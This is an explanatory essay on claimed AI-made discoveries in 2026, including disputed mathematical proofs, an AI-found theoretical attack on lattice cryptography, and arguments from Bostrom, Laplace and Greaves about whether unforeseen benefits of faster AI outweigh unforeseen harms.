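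On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its version assumes three published theorems, and reviewers still have to confirm that Axiom stated them correctly. If the extension is correct, it will be the first good sign that the method is useful beyond the problem Alpöge set out to solve.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not award the prize before the end of 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not decided whether Alpöge should get it. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean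 for mathematics?* quotes him as saying the rules date from "a pre-AI era". His hesitation is about credit and procedure, and gives no reason to doubt the proof.

### Two Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long asked whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The forced version of the question allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, while the unforced version allows no outside force.

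OpenAI published a solution to the forced version on 8 September 2026 and said 10,000 agents had produced it in a weekend. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related equations. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says Its AI Just Solved a 90-Year-Old Math Problem*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their approach and used it to finish first. OpenAI denies this. Tao pointed out in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on the blog What's new, that Alpöge and Buckmaster had themselves built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Whether or not Buckmaster's allegation is true, people had begun exploring this approach before any AI system did.

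OpenAI supplied Lean code with its paper. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A Lean check certifies only the theorem in the code, so an accompanying paper in English could still be wrong. Alpöge avoided this difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis by not publishing a paper.

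On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on the unforced version. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it. Tao described the argument as readable but incomplete. So OpenAI's September result is probably correct, but the stronger November result is still unconfirmed. Both concern questions that mathematicians had already asked.

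### How many results OpenAI released in October

On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics from an unreleased model, with roughly 375 results in just over 700 papers. Reports of its size range from 372 to 722, mainly because some count results and others count manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 "result families" of related work. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, relaying the New York Times, gives 377 results, a small difference that may come from how the papers were grouped. Understanding AI's figure of 706 is close to 722, so it probably counts manuscripts too, perhaps after withdrawals.

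OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one problem, about one attempt in eleven led to a published result. That is a high rate for research problems, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the number of attempts. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that when OpenAI announced ten results in August, it had not said how many other problems its model had failed to solve.

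OpenAI had many of the proofs checked in Lean and warned that the others might contain errors. Within days it had retracted or amended several papers, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI’s latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run his four tests on many of the findings.

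One result that experts examined especially closely shows that no zero of the zeta function has a first coordinate above ⅞. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the coordinate at exactly ½, but mathematicians had never before excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* described it on 19 October as a proof that human experts had "unpacked", unlike other recent AI proofs. A month later Alpöge's proof made the statement redundant, though the method used to prove it may still be useful elsewhere.

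OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published two, including a disproof of a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. The third was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as consistent mathematics. OpenAI withheld it while five physicists assessed whether it was correct. Until other people can read the proof, it is weak evidence.

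### An enzyme system and two research projects

Outside mathematics, there are fewer documented discoveries, and it is harder to establish who made them. AI-designed drugs are in trials and models have found weaknesses in cryptography, but the boldest claim of discovery came from biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, an account the New York Times covered in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

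If the group is right, the enzyme system may still be new to science, but people had found much of it before Claude did. Claude could have contributed anything from a decisive interpretation to just a summary. Dated laboratory notes and a full record of what the researchers typed would show which. Buckmaster raises the same worry about mathematics. He says it is unclear whether people who use these models unknowingly supply the ideas that later seem to come from the models.

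Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers were not yet public. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research projects from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects had a similar outcome.

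Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard on someone else's answer. The contrast with mathematics is still informative. An agent proving a theorem can find out at once whether a step is valid, but no program can check an open-ended researcher's judgement about which experiment is worth running or what the result means. If a larger sample shows the same result, mathematics will have been a poor guide to how soon AI can do science alone.

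### New theory or borrowed ideas

In the essay that argued an AI trained on electromagnetic data would never have found radio, Asimov Press gives two other reasons to doubt that current AI can produce new concepts. The first is the Automated Mathematician, a program from the late 1970s that Douglas Lenat designed to combine and vary simple ideas and keep the interesting ones. It reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers, but many of its concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into it. The second is that Hendrik Lorentz's theory, in which light travels through an invisible ether, at first explained the measurements about as well as Albert Einstein's theory of relativity. Einstein's was simpler and proved far more fruitful, but a system that chose theories only by how well they fit the data would have had no basis for choosing it over Lorentz's.

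The mathematics of 2026 weakens this argument, because a model that suggests a chain of √*X* theta lifts is doing more than fitting data. But most of the ingredients in Alpöge's proof came from people, since it builds on Stepanov's proof and theta functions are older than the Riemann hypothesis. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, made a similar point about that result, saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

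The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true and so did not look hard for a counterexample. In another case, Quanta Magazine reported that AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Kyle Stanford complained that professional scientists avoid unorthodox ideas. A model has no career to risk and can try such an idea for a few dollars, so it may find things people could have found long ago.

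The claim that AI has gone further and built new theory dates from about the start of December, when Mowshowitz wrote that an OpenAI paper potentially does "theory-building" instead of merely solving an existing problem. He added that a dispute over what the paper should have cited challenges this view. A missing citation matters more here than it would for an ordinary theorem, because it doesn't make a proof invalid, but a claim to have invented a concept fails if the concept was already in someone else's paper.

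OpenAI had the same trouble in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In August 2026 the company said that its ten new results concerned problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, Scientific American reported. The later proofs were new, which was a large improvement in ten months, but outsiders still had to trace where the ideas came from.

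The case for new theory is therefore unproven but not refuted, since a paper can omit a citation and still add a new concept.

### Correct, useful and not understood

An AI system might also make a discovery that nobody can follow. *The Legibility Problem*, an essay from Asimov Press, is named for the risk that scientific knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. Its main example is chess, where players trust the best programs because they win, even when grandmasters can't fully explain the moves.

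Until recently, mathematicians could hardly know that a theorem was true without knowing why, because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning. Lean can now check a proof without anyone following it. Many mathematicians think the reason is what matters. The Fields medallist William Thurston held that what mathematicians accomplish is to "advance human understanding of mathematics", according to Boston Review. Eugenia Cheng compared the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a fine achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

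People can use a result that they don't understand if they can test it another way. Mathematicians have published thousands of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them, even if nobody understood it. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works. A proof checker can confirm that the proof is correct, and clinical trials have shown that the drug is effective. There would be no such test for an AI system's new theory of how to run an economy, so people would be rash to act on it without following the argument.

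The essay's main concern is that useful discoveries could be lost in a mass of output that nobody has time to read. The October release showed how this might happen. One mathematician found a favourite problem among those OpenAI said it had solved, tried to read the paper, and told a colleague that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". The essay proposes public stores for AI findings and systems designed to explain discoveries, and opposes slowing down.

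The Riemann proof gives some hope that explanation can catch up. Within five days Anthropic's team had cut the code by a factor of more than 200, and Rubinstein had outlined the argument in 15 steps. AI systems helped with both. David Deutsch would predict this, since he thinks people can understand anything that anyone can explain. The history of chess is less encouraging. For some years the strongest players were people working with programs, but after DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared in 2017, a human partner added nothing. Alpöge's partnership with Claude could be equally brief.

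### What would count as an unforeseen discovery

Under the loosest definition, AI makes unforeseen discoveries every day, though many are trivial. A discovery supports the larger hopes for AI only if nobody had described the idea before, even in unpublished work that reached the model through its users, and people go on to use it for something other than the question that produced it.

The chain of theta lifts may pass the first test if number theorists find no earlier version. It would begin to pass the second if Axiom Math's extension holds up, and much more convincingly if the idea became useful outside number theory. The enzyme system fails the first test if the Copenhagen group's account is right. It is too early to judge the October papers, partly because OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't see how much of each idea came from the person who wrote the prompt.

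Researchers could also test directly whether AI can form new concepts, by training a model only on text written before 1860 and giving it the electrical measurements of the time. If the model proposed waves that travel through empty space, that would disprove the claim that such a system would never have found radio. The experiment would be difficult because much less text survives from before 1860 than developers now use, and because the researchers, who know the answer, might reveal it in their questions.

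Even a real success might be hard to recognise. Maxwell's 1865 theory predicted electromagnetic waves. Heinrich Hertz first produced them in his laboratory in the late 1880s, but when asked, he reportedly saw no use for them.

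## Whether unknown benefits outweigh unknown harms

Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. If he is right, nobody can know what harm those discoveries will do either. The symmetry objection to the hope for unforeseen discoveries is that unpredictability alone gives no more reason to expect unimagined benefits from AI than unimagined harms.

People can know something about discoveries in general without knowing what any particular discovery will be. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many will and that house fires do more harm than good. Optimists and pessimists both look for similar general facts about discoveries, which would show whether the unknown ones are good or bad on balance.

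### Bostrom's urn

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. People have drawn many balls, most of them white. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent a technology they know how to make.

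Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which so far only governments have produced. But physicists in the early 1930s had no way of knowing that it would be so difficult. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy with glass, metal and an electric current, since a few of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have wanted to.

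He also describes black balls that could cause disaster without a murderous individual. A new weapon might give each of two rival powers a strong reason to strike first. Millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to ruin, as drivers would if the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Or scientists might make a mistake. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

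Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

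The urn analogy shows how a good record could come before a disaster, but it gives no evidence that a black ball exists. It also leaves out that inventors choose where to look rather than drawing blindly, and that the harm an invention does depends on what other technology people have. A virus that would have devastated the world in 1900 might do far less damage to people who can design a vaccine in days and make it in months.

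### What could tip the balance

The optimist's best reply to the symmetry objection is that people can choose which discoveries to use. Suppose half of all discoveries would do 10 units of good and the other half 10 units of harm. If people used every one, the gains and losses would cancel out. If they tested them all and used only the good ones, the average across all discoveries would be 5 units of good. Drug companies do something like this when they abandon the many compounds that fail in trials.

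This works only if people can recognise a bad discovery in time and everyone who could use it decides not to. Suppose 100 laboratories could each make a dangerous organism, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A single inventor can also do enormous good, but usually needs more cooperation. For example, a virus can spread without anyone's consent, but a vaccine can stop an epidemic only if millions of people agree to take it.

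Optimists also point out that defences improve. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, but the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. This is a good reason to expect people to recover from most harmful discoveries, though not from irreversible losses.

The optimist's third argument is the historical record. For most of history nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and today about one in 25 does. Unforeseen discoveries such as antibiotics helped cause this decline. The decline is especially good evidence because it already accounts for many of the harms of technology, such as guns, pollution and car accidents.

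Pessimists reply that only survivors can look back on a good record, and some societies did not survive. After 1492, European ships brought diseases to the Americas, where people had no immunity to them. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 56 million people there had died by 1600, roughly a tenth of the world's population. War and enslavement added to the toll. For many American peoples, ocean navigation came close to being a black ball, a technology that destroys a civilization, even though they had not developed it themselves.

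The record is strong evidence that the average discovery has been good for people, but much weaker evidence about how bad the worst of a very large number of discoveries could be. People who agree about the average could therefore still disagree completely about whether to hurry.

### A thousand discoveries without a catastrophe

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century makes the disagreement easier to see. He wanted to know how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, and nobody knows anything else about it, Laplace put the chance that it will happen next time at

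(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Suppose people have made 1,000 major discoveries, and none has caused an existential catastrophe. Then *k* is 0, and the chance that the next discovery causes one is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The chance that it is safe is 1,001/1,002. If it is safe, the chance for the one after that is slightly better, at 1,002/1,003. To find the chance that the next 1,000 are all safe, multiply the individual chances:

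1,001/1,002 × 1,002/1,003 × … × 2,000/2,001 = 1,001/2,001

Almost everything cancels, because the bottom of each fraction is the top of the next. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1,000/2,001, or about half.

The exact count of past discoveries matters little. By Laplace's rule, a civilisation that has survived any large number of discoveries has roughly even odds of surviving as many again, whether that number is 1,000 or 10,000.

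If scientists make ten major discoveries a year, the next 1,000 will take a century. If AI raises that to 100 a year, they will take a decade. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about half in both cases, but in the first year it is about 1% at the slower pace and 9% at the faster one. The benefits also come sooner. Faster discovery leaves less time to build defences, though speed by itself doesn't make each discovery more dangerous.

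The effect of faster discovery on risk depends on where defences come from. Suppose defences that take 50 years to build would make all later discoveries safe. At ten discoveries a year, people would face 500 dangerous ones first, with a 500/1,501 chance of catastrophe, or about 33%. At 100 a year, they would face all 1,000 first, and the chance would be 50%. But if the defences were themselves discoveries, and people completed them at the 500th discovery, the risk would be 33% at either speed.

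Deutsch and Andreessen think of protection mainly as knowledge, which fits the second version. People who want more preparation think of laws, inspections, trained staff and replacement equipment, which AI may not speed up nearly as much. Because of this difference, the two groups could accept the same arithmetic and still recommend opposite policies.

### Why the answer could be almost anything

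The figure of one half should not be taken as a forecast. Laplace began by treating every possible chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Someone who thought this way before the first discovery would have given it a 50% chance of ending civilisation, which is hard to take seriously for fire or the wheel. Other starting assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption before the first discovery | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000, after 1,000 safe ones |
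|---|---|
| Every risk per discovery from 0 to 100% is equally likely (Laplace) | About 50% |
| Risks near 0 or 100% are likelier than those in between (the "Jeffreys prior") | About 29% |
| Even odds that no discovery can cause a catastrophe; otherwise as Laplace | About 0.05% |

The last figure is so low because Laplace's assumption gives a run of 1,000 safe discoveries a chance of only 1 in 1,001. Someone who began with even odds that catastrophe is impossible would therefore become almost certain that it is. That is too comforting, because the serious worry is a small risk. A thousand safe discoveries can rule out a high risk, but they are almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000 per discovery. At that risk, people would get through the first 1,000 safely about 90% of the time, and the next 1,000 would still carry a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe.

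Laplace's rule also requires past and future discoveries to be alike. Most past discoveries, such as the printing press, could never have ended civilisation, however people used them. Since 1945 scientists have given governments weapons that might, and they may give smaller groups similar power. This suggests that the past record makes the future look too safe. On the other hand, biologists now know far more than their predecessors about containing a dangerous experiment.

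The survivors' problem also affects the calculation. If 990 of 1,000 civilisations destroyed themselves, historians in the other ten would all find a record free of extinction and conclude by Laplace's rule that they had run little risk. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. It is strongest for disasters that leave nobody alive. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such a disaster from recent history is evidence that the risk is low. Survivors can also count near misses, such as the night in 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false.

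Together, these problems make the calculation useless for estimating the risk. The calculation still gives a reason not to rely on past safety if AI is about to produce as many discoveries as people have made so far. To learn more, people have to look at particular discoveries.

### Anthropic's attack on lattices

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a discovery that could have helped attackers. Websites and banks protect information with RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. No such computer exists yet, but governments are moving to "post-quantum" methods that should resist one. The main American standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers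 made the methods fast by using "structured" lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns.

Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to find improved attacks on HAWK, a candidate signature method, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both as substantial advances that did not affect any system in use. On 30 November, the company published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems faster than any earlier method, but only for lattices far larger than those in use.

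An invented example shows how an attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)⁴. For a key of size 1,024, the old attack takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For a key of size 1,048,576, the old attack takes 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the new one is much faster, but neither could ever finish.

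Anthropic's attack is similarly impractical at real key sizes. Three independent researchers who reviewed the paper before its publication told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of such a machine (NPR, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Building it would take far more atoms than the observable universe contains.

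The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, reached the same verdict. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on 16 November. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic" and notes that Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. But the cryptographers expect someone to improve the quantum attack soon, and they don't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. They advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources.

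In Bostrom's terms, the discovery was a light grey ball. It lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but may give attackers less to exploit. Cryptographers therefore learned of a possible weakness and a sturdier alternative on the same day. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make others trust it.

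The way the news came out also caused trouble. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming and would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later an Anthropic security engineer linked to the review group's website, and people began to speculate about a much worse discovery, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners.

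### What the agencies did not disclose

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography "currently in use". They said the advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the agencies did not name the systems or describe the discoveries.

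In a separate advisory, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, issued a statement of support. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* lists SpaceX as a ninth.

The warning and the lattice papers probably concern different discoveries. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed on something he could not yet describe, and that Anthropic's papers were completely separate. The NSA also left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance. Prince advised people to assume that anything relying on RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

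His advice fed rumours that an AI company had broken RSA, but no public evidence shows that anyone has broken deployed encryption. Kobeissi called the idea that 256-bit elliptic curves had been broken a hypothesis. According to Matishak and Martin in *Feds* (2026), the NSA suggested longer RSA keys, of 3,072 bits, as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet. That is weak evidence against a break of RSA at every key length, since it would be strange advice if officials believed in one, but it doesn't rule out a better attack on shorter keys. Prince and the agencies may well know something serious. Until they publish it, outsiders can't tell whether the discovery is a modest improvement or a very dangerous one.

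So far, these events support the optimist's point that people can choose how to use a discovery. The companies told the government before they told the public, and defenders got a warning. Cloudflare moved its deadline for a full transition from 2029 to 2027. It had a head start. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that 73% of browser connections to its network already used post-quantum encryption, though they still relied on older methods to prove who was at the other end.

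They also support the pessimist's point about time. American agencies have until 2030 to replace the way their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to replace signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Some equipment has its cryptography built in, so engineers can't simply update it. An AI model may find a new attack in weeks, but people still have to find and replace the vulnerable machines.

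Some of the damage could also be permanent. The NSA says that adversaries are already copying encrypted information to read when they can. A hospital that upgrades its encryption in 2028 can't protect records that a spy copied in 2025. Attackers also may not need to discover a code-breaking algorithm themselves. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that hackers might steal one from an AI company. One theft could be enough, while defenders would have to replace a very large number of systems.

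### Mirror bacteria

Scientists can sometimes describe a danger long before anyone can create it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Proteins in all known life consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror image, and biologists had begun to wonder about building a whole mirror-image bacterium.

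In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making a mirror cell themselves, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one. Immune systems often recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. Most food would have the wrong handedness for it, which might keep it from spreading, but it could live on nutrients that are identical to their own mirror images. The scientists thought it might cause lethal infections in many species and that people might never be able to remove it from the environment.

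"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that making a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, was at least a decade away. It asked funders not to support attempts to make one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. It did not ask chemists to stop working on mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Not making mirror bacteria therefore gives up relatively little, although they might have been a cheap way to manufacture such drugs.

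This case is hard to reconcile with the view that future benefits and harms are all equally unpredictable. The scientists could foresee a particular harm and judge it much larger than the likely benefits, without estimating how many possible discoveries would be catastrophic. But one good warning doesn't show that scientists usually foresee dangers, since nobody can list the ones they have overlooked. And a warning protects people only if everyone able to make the organism heeds it.

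### Cluelessness

Someone might still argue that people should decide based only on the effects of AI they can see, such as new drugs and recent accidents. If nobody can tell whether the unknown effects will be good or bad, perhaps they cancel out.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves explained in "Cluelessness" (2016) when this reasoning works. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. You delay him and several drivers by a few seconds, which shifts when people meet and changes which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might be a tyrant or cure a disease, but you have no reason to think either is more likely if you help than if you don't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The unknown effects may be enormous, but it is reasonable to treat them as cancelling out and help the stranger.

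Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for situations in which people have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is donating to a charity that prevents malaria. The donation saves children, and it may also affect population size, the economy and politics for generations. There are arguments that these later effects will be good and others that they will be bad. Because the arguments aren't symmetrical, assuming that they balance isn't justified.

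The unknown effects of AI belong in the second group. People's ability to reject bad discoveries is a reason to expect them to be good, but the power of a single user is a reason to expect the opposite. These reasons may not be equally strong.

Suppose the visible benefits of faster AI exceed the visible harms by 5 units. If the unknown effects averaged exactly zero, faster AI would be better by 5 units. But someone who is complexly clueless might be able to say only that the average lies somewhere between a loss of 50 and a gain of 50. The total could then be anywhere from a loss of 45 to a gain of 55, which doesn't show whether faster AI is better. Leaving out the unknown effects would mean assuming, without a reason, that they average zero.

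Cluelessness doesn't favour caution either, because slowing down has unknown effects too. A delay might hold back a discovery that would have prevented a later disaster. Greaves's distinction is a reason not to ignore the unknown effects, and not to claim that they obviously favour one side. People can sometimes learn more about these effects, though. Biologists once had only vague hopes and worries about mirror bacteria, and they learned which mattered more by working out what the bacteria would eat and what could kill them.

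## What delay costs and what it buys

Nobody can add up the unknown effects of AI, but it is fairly clear that during a delay, people die waiting for cures and researchers get more time to make AI safe. How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad because of what it does for people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. Nick Bostrom has written about timing from both views, 23 years apart, and reached very different conclusions.

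### Ten million years for one percentage point

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom began with the case against delay. The supercluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

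Bostrom then argued that this reasoning favors caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically speed up or delay technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years uses up 1% of it. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it, so reducing its probability by one percentage point saves about 1% of the future on average. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

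This calculation assumes that future lives will be worth living, that each one counts no matter how many others there are, and that it doesn't matter when people live. If people instead discounted future well-being by 1% a year, a one-year delay would reduce the future's value by about 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay rather than 10 million. But at that discount rate, one death today would matter as much as roughly 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which few people would defend.

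Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should care more about speed, because people alive today have to survive long enough to benefit.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

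His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Call the chance of failure *x*. Launching increases life expectancy if

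(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives about 2.9%, so a launch is worthwhile if it has at least that chance of success. In other words, *x* must be below about 97%. The general form is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's chance of dying per year (the hazard rate) before superintelligence, and *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch. In the example, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it.

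The 97% cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good, and to 93% if life became ten times as good. Benefits that nobody can imagine are therefore a strong reason not to give up superintelligence for good, but few people in the dispute over pace want to abandon it permanently. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

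### When to stop waiting

Someone who can wait has to compare the risk of launching now with the risk of dying before a safer launch. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces it at a steady rate *k*. Waiting another year increases the chance of a successful launch by about *k* × *P*. It also gives the person one more ordinary year of life, which is worth 1/1,400, or *m*₁, of the long life to come. In return, the person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year. That death costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is *m*₀ × (1 − *P*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

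*kP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*)

Rearranging this shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the launch point is a risk of 18.6%. Reaching that point takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and about eight months from 20%. If the risk starts below 18.6%, it is best to launch immediately.

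Bostrom derives the same rule in Appendix A of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by maximising expected years of life, and the waiting times match the paper's table. Another entry in that table, a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, looks like a mistake, because his formula gives 31.4 years.

People should wait longest when safety research reduces the risk slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because they would die faster than the launch became safer. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, and if it cuts the risk by 90% a year, only 1.7 years.

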